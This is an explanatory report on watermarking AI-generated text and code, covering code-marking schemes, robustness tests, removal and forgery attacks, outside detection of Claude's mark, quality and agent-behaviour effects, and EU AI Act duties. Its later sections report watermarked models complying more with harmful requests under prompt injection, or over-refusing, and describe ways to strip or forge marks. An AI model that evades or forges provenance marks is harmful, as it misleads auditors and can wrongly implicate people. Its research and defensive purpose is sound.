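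That function is too short for the whole name. In a typical file of about 94 lines, 21 variables provide 42 bits and 22 expressions provide another 22, for a total of 64. The software adds 8 bits for error correction to the 24-bit name, so the file can store each of the resulting 32 bits twice. A key determines which bit goes where. If someone reverses three expressions, they will probably change one copy of three different bits. The two copies of each will then differ, so the detector treats those bits as missing and reconstructs them from the rest.

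With no edits to the marked code, the detector recovered the name from all 1,750 Python files tested, including code by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and found no names in the unmarked versions. No false positives in 1,750 tests is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.17%. The paper's much lower figure, about 1 in 17 million, is calculated by treating unmarked code as random bits.

Choi and colleagues verified that every marked file was valid Python, but they did not report running the programs against tests. Some of their pairs are equivalent only in certain cases. For numbers, `a + b` equals `b + a`, but if `a` is the text "New " and `b` is "York", swapping them turns "New York" into "YorkNew ". Python variables do not declare their types, so a tool cannot always tell which case applies. Renaming can also break other files. In the prime-number example, `num_val` is the function's input,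 so renaming it would break any program that calls `check_prime(num_val=7)`.

The changes may also be noticeable. Python programmers rarely call a variable `NumVal` or write `1 >= NumVal`, and a reviewer may well ask why the code does. Kim and colleagues similarly say that the edits made by ACW and SrcMarker often look unnatural.

An auditor also has to know where the marked code begins and ends. The detector numbers the names and expressions in order, so extra code can shift the numbering. If the tool marked the merge function by itself and the developer then pasted it into a larger file, the auditor might have to extract the original lines before testing them.

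### Training a network to place the mark

Instead of the fixed rules, SrcMarker uses one neural network to choose variable names and structural changes, and another to read the mark. It stores a 4-bit signature and supports C, C++, Java and JavaScript. Choi and colleagues built a Python version and trained it on 20,000 files. This version recovered the signature from 89.8% of the shortest test files but only 59.1% of the longest, partly because the network reads at most 256 tokens.

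Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign*, argue that SrcMarker's network is too small to learn enough about code. Their system, RoSeMary, starts from CodeT5, a model already trained on millions of code files. They train it for three goals at once: the marked code should stay close to the original in the network's internal representation, the watermark reader should recover the signature, and the signature should remain recoverable after random disturbances to the edits. They report an AUROC of 0.97 with the code's functionality preserved.

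Training for similarity cannot guarantee that the marked program behaves like the original, though limiting the network to renaming and known transformations reduces the risk. A more basic weakness is that the signature has only four bits, so even a perfect match gives a z of only 2, and one unmarked program in 16 would match by chance. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 takes at least 14 bits, so at least four functions would each have to carry the signature.

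RoSeMary lets an auditor verify a watermark without seeing the provider's secret signature. If a provider reveals its signature to prove that a program is marked, other people can use it to erase or change the mark, and the code has few good places for a new one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The provider proves that the extracted signature matches its own closely enough, and anyone can verify the proof in under 120 milliseconds.

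### What each method requires

| Method | Needed to add the mark | Needed to find it, besides any key or secret settings | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | The model's probabilities | The model or a close relative, preferably with the prompt | None |
| STONE | The model's probabilities and a list of syntax tokens | The tokenizer and the same list | None |
| ACW | Finished code and a parser | A parser | None |
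| SrcMarker and RoSeMary | Finished code, a parser and a trained network | A trained network | 4 bits |
| MATRIX | Finished code and a parser | A parser | Varies with the code |
| Scheme of Choi and colleagues | Finished code and a parser | A parser | 24 bits |

Methods that depend on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, need little computation and work with any model, but a fragment cut from the middle of a function may not parse. A token-based detector such as STONE's can score any fragment, although a short one provides little evidence. A company that sells access to its own model can easily get its token probabilities, but one that builds a coding tool on someone else's model may only be able to rewrite the finished code.

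Some methods are also designed for code already expected to carry a mark. *SynMark* (2026), for example, adds a message during generation in blocks of two bits. Its detector outputs a message, and the evaluation measures how many bits are correct. An auditor with a file of unknown origin first needs to test whether it carries a mark.

### What Anthropic says about code

Claude's watermark works during generation, and Anthropic says it covers output from supported models in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's August 2026 explanation, the watermark does not apply where a different term would break the code, so code generally has less watermarking than some other kinds of text. The watermark can apply where the choice of term is arbitrary, and Anthropic gives comments as an example.

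This fits how the tournament works, but the method does not depend on whether a token is in a comment. If the model was equally likely to choose any of several names, the first use of `newest` could carry as much evidence as a word of prose, unless there is a special rule for code. Anthropic does not say whether it has such a rule.

The company also says that the watermark will "by definition" have a negligible effect on the code produced. Changing a word in a comment does not itself change how the program runs, but the model uses the comment as context when it writes the next line. The changed word may therefore lead to different code, as any other randomly sampled word might.

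Neither of Anthropic's two pages gives a detection rate for code or a comparison of pass rates. The nearest public evidence is the poor result for SynthID's public version on code, but Claude uses different models and settings, so its results could be better or worse. Anthropic has opened its detector to eligible organizations, including independent researchers and some enterprises, and promises more technical guidance. An organization with access could test functions it knows Claude wrote, with and without their comments. Comparing the results would show how much of the evidence for the watermark is in the code itself.

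## Testing what survives editing and what outsiders can learn or forge

An organization with access to Claude's detector could also edit functions it knows Claude wrote and note when the detector stops finding the watermark. The result would depend heavily on how it set up the test, which is one reason published robustness figures differ so widely.

### What a sound test keeps fixed

A detector that finds 90% of edited watermarked texts is of little use if it also flags half of all human writing, so a robustness test needs a fixed false-positive rate. Editing can also change the scores of unmarked text, so Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, paraphrased human-written texts as well as marked ones. Their SynthID detector flagged 10 of the 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

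Testers also have to report how long the texts are and how often the detector works before anyone edits them. *Watermarks Without Verification* set a 1% false-positive rate separately for each length and ran the public version of SynthID-Text on unedited prose. The detector found 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, the minimum length under the EU's code of practice, and between 56% and 59% at 400 tokens. On code, it was close to chance even before editing, so an editing test would have had almost nothing to measure.

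Tests should increase edits in steps, because a single result can't show where a watermark begins to fail. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tests models that fill in many parts of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. With responses averaging 275 tokens and a 1% false-positive rate, it gradually raises the share of changed words, then tests paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back. For code, *CLASP* (2025) renames a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the variables, and separately applies up to three random changes to each program. It also checks how many programs still pass their tests.

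Tests of watermark removal also need to check text quality, because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the text. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a removal only if the result also passes an automatic quality check. By that measure, ordinary rewriting by a language model did better on web text than the method that removed watermarks most often.

An auditor also needs to know how edited text scores, since a low score might mean that a person wrote the text or that editing damaged the mark. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on audits under the EU's AI Act, proposes comparing the text with both unmarked and marked examples. The auditor can then set separate limits on wrongly attributing a text to the model and wrongly clearing it. The marked examples need to have been edited in the ways that the provider says its mark survives.

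### How much signal scattered edits remove

In schemes that use the h preceding tokens, a token in the edited text still provides evidence only if it and the h tokens before it are all original, so changing one token can also remove the evidence from the h tokens after it. If someone replaces a share e of the tokens at random places, about (1 − e)^(h+1) of the signal remains. The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so an auditor needs about 1/(1 − e)^(2(h+1)) times as much text to reach the same score.

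| Tokens replaced | Signal left if h is 1 | Signal left if h is 4 | Text needed for the same score if h is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 1.7 times as much |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 2.9 times as much |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 9.3 times as much |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | About 1,000 times as much |

SynthID-Text's watermark at each token depends on the four preceding tokens, so changing one token also removes the evidence from the next four. Edits therefore do much less damage when they are consecutive than when they are scattered. If an editor rewrites 20 consecutive tokens in a 200-token passage, only those 20 and the next four stop providing evidence, so 88% of the signal remains.

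Mixing watermarked text into human writing disrupts the watermark only where the two meet, so an auditor who tests the watermarked passage on its own recovers nearly all of the signal.

Anthropic says that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", while replacing every word will. The table supports this for a long article. In a short article whose watermark was barely detectable before editing, replacing one word in ten could be enough to hide it.

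### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase usually leaves some phrases intact, but if the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, only runs of at least five original tokens still count. Tamim and Khan summarize results from WaterPark, a 2025 test of ten watermarks against twelve kinds of attack. Moderate paraphrasing lowered SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. Under the same paraphrasing, the detector found 85.8% of green-list texts from one model and 33.4% from another, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for the next. A single pass through ChatGPT brought every watermark below 30%. The 99.8% for unedited text is also far above the 39% in *Watermarks Without Verification*, presumably because the two tests used different models, settings, detectors and text lengths.

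Tamim and Khan paraphrased texts with a small open model and kept only the paraphrases close in meaning to the originals. Every green-list text that the detector had originally found escaped detection after paraphrasing, as did 58 of 59 SynthID paraphrases, but those 59 came from only six original texts. The detectors had missed between 70% and 83% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing, so the marks were already weak.

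Translation normally replaces all the original tokens, and *Watermarks Without Verification* concludes from earlier work that the watermark does not survive. But Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries a watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the new text.

Some newer schemes tie the mark to meaning, which changes less than wording when text is edited. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) compute the signal from the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of both the candidate token and its context. A synonym has an embedding similar to the original word's, so swapping words weakens the signal gradually instead of erasing it. Schäfer and colleagues report especially good results for translation. *DenMark* (2026) uses meaning in a watermark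 for diffusion language models. Across 48 combinations of models, texts and rewriting methods, its detector found an average of 80% of rewritten texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 44% for the best earlier scheme.

These gains worsen the trade-off between surviving edits and resisting forgery, because the mark also stays on more texts that someone has altered to say something harmful.

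Nobody outside Anthropic has published comparable figures for Claude's mark. Within a week of the August 2026 announcement, a tool advertised as able to remove the mark had more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Watermarks Without Verification* found no published evidence that the tool worked. In some of the same online discussions, people also described the mark as impossible to remove.

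### Renaming, comment removal and refactoring

Programmers can change code heavily without affecting what it does, so editing threatens a watermark more in code than in prose. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, were the first to study this in depth. They marked Python functions from two open models with the green-list watermark and with Unigram, a variant that uses one fixed green list for the whole text. Each function had about 100 tokens, and the detector caught fewer than 30% of the marked functions even without edits, so they tested functions in groups of three.

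| Model and edits | Green list: detected | Unigram: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, no edits | 79% | 76% |
| Llama-7B, five renamings | 57% | 20% |
| Llama-7B, five mixed edits | 34% | 14% |
| CodeLlama-7B, no edits | 82% | 72% |
| CodeLlama-7B, five renamings | 70% | 25% |
| CodeLlama-7B, five mixed edits | 35% | 12% |

Renaming does so much damage because names recur. In the merge function, `newest` appears five times. If it is a single token and the mark depends on the four preceding tokens, renaming it throughout can spoil up to 25 tokens. Unigram did worse, even though it doesn't depend on preceding tokens and so should survive editing better. This is possibly because a name has the same color everywhere under Unigram, so one frequently used green name can supply much of the score, and renaming it removes all of that.

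Suresh and colleagues kept the detector's threshold fixed, but the false-positive rate still changed. With Llama-7B, two other kinds of edit raised the green-list watermark's false-positive rate from 0% to 6%.

Later tests have separated the kinds of edit more carefully. *MCGMark* tested four watermarks against eight kinds of edit, using 4,800 edited programs, and found that large-scale comment removal significantly weakened the green-list watermark. *PromptMark* hides its signal in the first letters of names and comments, and its detection had an AUROC of 0.983 on unedited code. Detection held up after comments were deleted but was vulnerable to systematic renaming and large-scale refactoring.

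Reformatting should have less effect on schemes that parse the program, because line breaks and indentation don't change the names or expressions those schemes use. A scheme that includes whitespace in the preceding context can lose evidence at every line the formatter changes.

*SynMark* is designed to make watermarks survive renaming. It sorts the preceding code into one of a set of categories, learned from programs that do the same thing in different words, and combines that category with the key instead of using the exact preceding tokens. Two versions of a function that differ only in their names should usually fall into the same category, so the detector can still find the pattern. After renaming and after random changes, it recovered 8-bit messages better than competing schemes, though it still puts some code in the wrong category.

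Nie and colleagues report that *MATRIX*, which has separate channels for names and structure, improves on earlier schemes by 7.70% to 26.67% under various attacks. They assume the attacker doesn't know the exact rules for the edits, because someone who did could rewrite every place that might carry the mark. That assumption is fragile for a widely used tool, since its rules could leak.

Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to read, is a harsher test. *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied four ordinary obfuscation tools to code marked with three schemes that depend on preceding tokens, including SynthID. After obfuscation, AUROC scores clustered around 0.5, the level of random guessing. This result doesn't cover schemes such as *MATRIX* that use the code's structure instead of short runs of tokens. Obfuscated code looks strange,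 so a developer who wanted colleagues to maintain the merge function would be unlikely to submit it, but could ask a model to refactor the function instead, which changes many of the same features and leaves the code readable.

### Why a determined editor can win

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could end this contest. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

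1. The attacker can judge whether a text is as good a response to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a feasible number of such changes can lead from one good response to almost any other.

In the proof, an attacker makes one small change after another and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on where it started, just as a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order. It is now a random good response to the prompt, unrelated to the key. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag such a response about 1% of the time. If it flagged such responses much more often, it would also flag good responses that had nothing to do with the model. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker never uses the key or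 the detector.

An attacker has more freedom than a paraphraser because the final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

*Watermarks in the Sand* also tested the idea on news passages generated by Llama 2. A weaker open model made the changes, and GPT-3.5 or reward models, which are trained to score answers, judged them. The green-list watermark's average z-score fell from 6.24 to 1.63, below the detection threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, and two other watermarks failed in the same way. GPT-4, as a separate judge, only slightly preferred the originals.

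Better models make the first assumption easier to meet, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognize one. The paper also includes a thought experiment in which a user adds many arbitrary conditions to a request. With enough conditions, only one good answer may satisfy them all, and a model that still answers correctly has no choices left in which to hide a mark.

The second assumption depends more on the task. According to *Disappearing Ink*, the original argument does not fit code well, because a random change often breaks a program, while an essay often stays good after one. The paper therefore replaces random changes with rules that preserve a program's behavior. These rules can't turn every correct program into every other, so programs fall into separate families, and the shuffling argument works only within a family. To complete the proof, the paper assumes that the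 detector flags about the same share of programs in each family, which held in 96% of the 1,620 families tested. If this assumption holds in general, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate misses about 99% of marked programs after enough changes.

A mark could still survive ordinary use, such as a developer pasting in a function and renaming two variables, because both results concern someone willing to keep changing the text until none of the original choices remain. The results are also consistent with the theorem that pseudorandom codes survive random errors. Random errors are a specified kind of change, and a mark that resists them is weak in this sense. *Watermarks in the Sand* lists uses for weak marks, such as keeping generated text out of training data and making deception harder, but for an auditor they work best on people who weren't trying to hide anything.

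### Learning the pattern and forging the mark

Outsiders can also try to add a model's watermark to text it didn't write. Someone who collects enough of the model's output can estimate some of the choices the key favors and write text that follows them. Researchers at ETH Zurich succeeded in about 80% of attempts to forge watermarks and 85% of attempts to remove them, according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). Nikola Jovanović, one of the researchers, still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI-generated text.

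In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev wrote in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that the behavior of SynthID-Text, the scheme in Gemini, under attack was still largely unexplored. *DITTO* (2025) reported forging both green-list and SynthID watermarks by training another model on watermarked output.

Detectors accept more forgeries than a careful reader would. In *MarkSec*, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the texts from one forging method, but only 47% to 64% of attempts also passed the quality check. That method used the marked model's token probabilities, which a service can withhold. Another method in the study needed only samples of text.

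Forgery would be most useful for text that the model refuses to write. For anything else, a forger can ask the model to rewrite the text, and the mark will be genuine. A colleague could have Claude rewrite the comments and names in a contractor's handwritten function, then accuse the contractor of breaking a promise not to use AI. With enough rewritten text, a detector would correctly report that Claude had been involved, but not who had used it.

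A forger could put a vendor's mark on destructive code that the vendor's model never produced. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) warn that forgery could damage the provider's reputation, and that people could use the possibility of forgery to escape responsibility for real output. If a mark contains a user number, a forger could also incriminate a particular customer. Anthropic says Claude's mark contains no such number, so a forged one could implicate the company but not a customer.

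Gloaguen and colleagues propose a statistical test to tell forged marks from genuine ones. A forger who learned the pattern from samples knows it only for phrases in those samples, which can leave traces in the forged text. The test cannot help the contractor, because the mark in the contractor's function is genuine.

### Telling from outside that a model is watermarked

In principle, finding out whether a model uses a watermark is easier than forging one. A tester can repeatedly ask the model to choose between the same words while varying the words that come before them. An ordinary model's preferences also depend on context, so the test has to look for shifts that the meaning of the words doesn't explain. A positive result is evidence that the model uses a watermark, but it doesn't let the tester check whether an individual text carries one.

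*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) developed tests of this kind and applied them to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The results did not establish that any of them carried a watermark. Anthropic had not announced a watermark at the time.

Desyatirikov ran the published test for green-list marks on Claude in November 2026, after Anthropic had said that Claude's text was watermarked (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). The test found no mark in any of ten configurations, although it found one in a reference system on his own machine with similar amounts of data.

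His controlled experiments suggest why. SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If the software also counts contexts in the user's prompt, a test that puts the chosen context into the prompt turns off the mark at the point it measures, while the rest of the output stays marked.

In a redesigned test, Desyatirikov found a substantial context-dependent shift in Claude Fable and none in two sibling models used as controls. But Claude refused only some of the requests, which broke the rules he had set in advance, so the formal result is inconclusive. He also could not show that the watermark caused the shift. This is still the closest anyone outside the company has come to confirming the watermark from Claude's output alone.

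A successful test of this kind would rule out undetectability only in the strict cryptographic sense. That would be consistent with Anthropic's statements, since the company openly announces that the pattern exists and says it is undetectable "to the reader". If a provider did meet the cryptographic standard, outsiders could not confirm from the model's answers that its text was marked, and would need a detector or an audit.

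### Opening the detector to the public

A public detector would let the contractor check the accusation and researchers measure error rates and resistance to editing. The simplest way to provide one is to publish the key, but the green list and tournament methods use the same key to add the mark and to detect it, so anyone with the key could also forge the mark.

A provider can prevent this direct kind of forgery by keeping the key on its server and answering queries, but outsiders can still learn from the answers. In the earlier example of a 200-token file with 78 green tokens, losing four of them would lower the z-score from 4.57 to 3.92, just below a threshold of 4. Someone with access to the detector could stop editing as soon as the answer changed, keeping almost all of the original, while someone without it might rewrite half the file to be safe. A forger could use the same answers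 to see which attempts worked.

*Watermarks Without Verification* recommends that providers release a detector that reports a score instead of only a verdict, because researchers need scores to test claims about how well watermarks survive editing. A score would also help an attacker, who could see the effect of edits too small to change the verdict. Limiting queries or giving scores only to approved researchers reduces the risk, but people accused because of a detector's verdict then depend on someone else to check it.

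Using separate keys for marking and testing prevents forgery but not removal, because anyone with the public key can keep editing and testing until the mark is gone. RoSeMary, the code watermark by Zhang and colleagues, uses a zero-knowledge proof to keep the secret signature hidden, but an accused developer would need the signature's owner to take part in the test.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

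A model trained on another model's marked output can pick up part of the mark without being given the key. If "overcast" follows a certain phrase unusually often in the training texts, the new model learns to write it more often there too. *DITTO* uses this effect to forge marks, which is evidence that marks can pass between models. But it also adjusts the strength of the imitated mark, so its results don't show how much would carry over through ordinary training on a mixture of marked and unmarked text.

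The new model should inherit the pattern more weakly when it depends on more preceding tokens, since the model sees each combination less often. Tamim and Khan also cite work showing that people who train a model on another's output can remove the traces. A provider that found its mark in another model's answers would have some evidence of copying, but a missing mark would not rule copying out.

Authors can also mark documents to learn whether someone later trains a model on them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) does this without changing the visible text. In a test on 2,000 documents, its marks withstood several simple edits better than look-alike characters did, but they were highly vulnerable to paraphrase and to translation into another language and back. The paper argues that paraphrasing or translating an entire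 training set in this way would be expensive and lower its quality.

Inheritance gives the auditor another possible explanation for a positive result. A function that tests positive for Claude's mark may have come from another company's model trained on Claude's output, and the developer who used that model could truthfully say they had never opened Claude.

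## Checking whether the mark changes quality or behaviour

A watermark could make individual answers worse, make answers to the same prompt more alike, or change what an agent does. A reader can judge the quality of a single answer, but needs many answers to the same prompt to notice a loss of variety, and a record of what an agent did to notice a change in its actions.

### Ratings of individual answers

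The largest test of quality is the live Gemini trial. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

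The precision of this result depends on how many responses users rated, which may be a small fraction of the total. If they rated one response in a hundred, each model would have had about 100,000 ratings. If 80% of those were positive, the margin of error on the difference between the models' thumbs-up rates would be about 0.35 percentage points. A larger loss in an uncommon task could also go unnoticed in the average. If 1% of the ratings were for poems and their thumbs-up rate fell by ten points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.1 points.

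Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which raters saw watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B side by side for 3,000 questions. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. A sample of this size has a margin of error of at least 1.8 points, so a preference of 51% to 49% for the unwatermarked answers could have gone undetected. Together, the two studies make a large loss of quality in ordinary chat very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

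*Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, by Goedecke, describes a much smaller test of whether readers could spot the mark at all. An open Qwen3 model wrote three answers to each of ten questions, and one answer in each set was marked with SynthID-Text. Goedecke reports that readers could not pick out the marked answers. Renting the processor cost about two dollars, so other people could easily repeat the test with more questions.

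Anthropic says its internal testing found no impact on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. Its announcement gives no data from those tests, such as how many answers Anthropic compared or how it measured creativity. The only figures a reader can check are Google's, which come from other models.

### The complaint that marking makes writing worse

Critics of Anthropic's August 2026 announcement argued that a tool must write worse if it chooses words for any purpose other than good writing. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes the blogger Gruber, who called it unacceptable to sacrifice even "an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. 404 Media objected that Anthropic's example treats "overcast" and "grey" as interchangeable.

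"Overcast" describes the clouds, while "gray" can also describe the light or the mood. But a model without a watermark also chooses between them at random, writing "gray" half the time and "overcast" 30% of the time in the earlier example. A distortion-free watermark keeps those odds on average, so if "gray" is the better word, models with and without the watermark choose it equally often. The criticism is therefore about random sampling. It applies more strongly to the green list, which changes the odds.

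*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes experts' replies to the news outlet Euractiv. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analysis at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that this was why the EU's code of practice had a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed, and a European Commission spokesperson also rejected the criticism. Bontcheva and Pedreschi co-chaired the drafting of the code, so they were defending their own work.

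Bontcheva's point about short texts also depends on the type of watermark. A distortion-free mark doesn't harm a short text any more than a long one. Quality would suffer if a provider biased the choice of words more strongly to make up for the weaker evidence in a short text.

### Why answers can become more alike

A watermark that uses one key for everyone steers the responses to identical prompts toward the same words, as in the earlier example of a hundred people asking about the weather.

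The formula for one round of the tournament shows the size of the effect. Suppose two people send the same prompt, and the model is equally likely to write "cup" or "mug" next, so without a watermark they get different words half the time. Let D be the chance that their words differ. On average over keys, one round changes it to:

D′ = D − D²/4

When two words are equally likely, the chance that two answers generated with the same key will use different ones falls from 50% to about 44% after one round and to less than 11% after thirty. Averaged over keys, each word still has a probability of exactly one half. The effect is weaker in a full answer, because once the two texts differ in a word, the next four draws use different values.

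This matters to anyone who asks for several attempts and keeps the best. If a coding tool has a 40% chance of fixing a bug, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a fix, while five identical attempts still have a 40% chance. A test that scored answers one at a time would not detect the harm, because each attempt is as good as before. SynthID-Text falls between these extremes because its draws are still partly random.

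Turning the mark off for repeated contexts doesn't prevent the loss of variety if the software only records contexts within a single response. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks* (2025) argues that a guarantee for a single query gives "a false sense of security" about quality, because people usually interact with a model over several rounds. Neither the Gemini ratings nor the side-by-side comparison could reveal this problem, since each user or rater judged an answer without seeing what other people had received. Anthropic's finding about creativity doesn't rule it out either, because a story can be as inventive as before and still resemble the one the next user gets.

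### How a mark can affect an agent

An agent acts by writing text that other software carries out. To look up a customer, for example, it might write the name of a search tool followed by the customer's email address. The format of these calls hardly varies, so the same few tokens may come just before the tool's name every time.

Suppose the model gives the right tool a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%. As the number of rounds grows, the key comes closer to fixing the choice in a given context, until about one key in ten would select the wrong tool almost every time and the other nine would almost never select it. These biases tend to cancel out in an essay because the contexts keep changing, but an agent that repeats the same context could make the same mistake repeatedly.

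Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, notes that the names and punctuation in a tool call are usually predictable, and that the values passed to the tool leave more room for choice. Rewording a search query may be harmless, but changing the recipient of an email could do harm.

### Lasso Security's experiment

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026, tested whether such changes occur. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents carry hidden risks. Its researcher Andrea Siposova used SynthID-Text in the configuration that preserves probabilities on average and called the resulting changes in behavior "sampling drift".

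According to Blanco, the study covered seven open models from the Phi, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. It used the unmodified public code from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, with 30 tournament rounds and four preceding tokens for each draw. The study ran each test item twice with the same random seed, once with the mark and once without. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, adds that the tool-calling tests ran at temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1.0. These tests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model writes the right call with the right values.

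Six of the seven models made fewer correct tool calls with the watermark. Phi-4's marked and unmarked runs differed on 16.8% of tool-call decisions. Lasso also tested whether models refused harmful requests, both normally and under prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the model's own. Gemma-3-27b's marked and unmarked runs differed in 6.0% of cases normally and 23.5% under prompt injection. Its rate of complying with harmful requests showed a net increase of as much as 12.5 percentage points.

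Lasso reports disagreement as well as the net change because opposite changes can cancel out. If, among a hundred requests, ten refusals become answers and ten answers become refusals, the refusal rate stays the same even though the model treats twenty requests differently.

But the disagreement rate includes ordinary random variation. Using the same seed does not control for this, because the watermark changes how the software turns random numbers into tokens. One changed token can then alter the rest of the answer, just as a new seed could. If an unmarked model makes one tool call 91% of the time and another 9% of the time, two independent runs would differ about 16% of the time, which is close to the figure for Phi-4.

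Lasso compared the watermark with a change of temperature, and on some models the watermark caused more disagreement than the temperature change did. This gives a sense of scale, but a second unmarked run with a new seed would be a better baseline. If the temperature comparison reused the seed, many of the draws would have come out the same at both temperatures, which would make the watermark's effect look large by comparison.

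The net changes are better evidence, since a new seed should move about as many answers one way as the other. If each of the seven models were equally likely to score higher or lower, six or more would score lower about 6% of the time, so the result suggests a general loss but doesn't establish one. The rise of 12.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest shift reported, and the largest of several results tends to overstate the typical effect. Lasso found that the effect depended on both the model and the key, which is expected when the guarantee holds only on average over keys.

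Verma, Phan and Trivedi had already found changes in refusals when they tested two kinds of watermark on several models in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too much. These effects remained after they accounted for the loss of fluency. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (2025), a Llama model refused a harmful request without a mark and answered it with a green-list mark at δ = 2. The green list deliberately changes probabilities, so this result can't be applied directly to SynthID-Text. The excessive refusals are also a reason not to assume that every shift makes a model less safe. Nová, in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, draws the same conclusion from Lasso's results.

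Verma and colleagues propose generating several marked answers and having a separate model pick the one that best meets standards of safety, truthfulness and helpfulness. Two to four answers were enough to restore most of the original behavior without weakening detection. But generating four answers takes about four times as much computation as generating one, and the method works only if the answers differ, which is less likely with a fixed key.

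Lasso did not measure Claude, whose watermark key and exact settings are secret. Its figures also don't contradict Anthropic's announcement, which reports no impact on the content, creativity or readability of text but gives no results for tool calls or refusals. Blanco points out that the watermark also applies to developers who build their own agents on Claude. Lasso advises these developers to repeat their safety tests with the exact watermark settings they will use, which is sensible even if much of the disagreement it measured was ordinary randomness. Testing each item many times with and without the watermark would show whether it makes an error more common or only changes when the error happens.

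### Speed and cost

Dathathri and colleagues measured a 0.57% delay for a 30-round tournament on Gemma 7B, which would add 44 milliseconds to a 500-token answer that takes 7.8 seconds. Aaronson's rule and the green list added about half as much. The extra computation does not increase with model size, so the relative delay should be smaller for larger models.

A watermark can slow generation more when the system uses speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The speed depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. Suppose the small model drafts three tokens per pass and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. A pass then produces about 2.95 tokens on average. If a watermark lowered that chance to 70%, a pass would produce about 2.53, and the same text would take about 17% longer.

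The faster of Dathathri and colleagues' two methods avoids this loss. In their test, Gemma 2B drafted three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, and the acceptance rate was very similar with and without the mark. This method can lose some of the signal, so they also developed a learned score that partly makes up for it.

Anthropic says Claude's watermark adds no tokens and doesn't change the price of using or serving the model.

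## Working out what the law requires to be marked

A company that sells AI tools in the European Union can't avoid these side effects by leaving all its text unmarked, because EU law now requires a mark on much of it. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that adds a mark but offers no way to detect it has not fully complied.

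The guidelines are the most detailed official account of what Article 50 covers, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the text of July 20, 2026 would apply only after it was formally adopted in every EU language. By November 5, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed the text as adopted and provided it in 23 languages.

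### Who has to add the mark

A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. It is still a provider if it offers the system for free, publishes it as open source or has its offices outside the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems that are not sold in the EU if people use their output there, but the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself.

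The obligation applies to the finished system, not to the model inside it. If a startup builds a coding tool on another company's model and sells it under its own name, the startup is the tool's provider. The startup may rely on a watermark added by the model's maker, but it is still responsible for showing that the tool complies.

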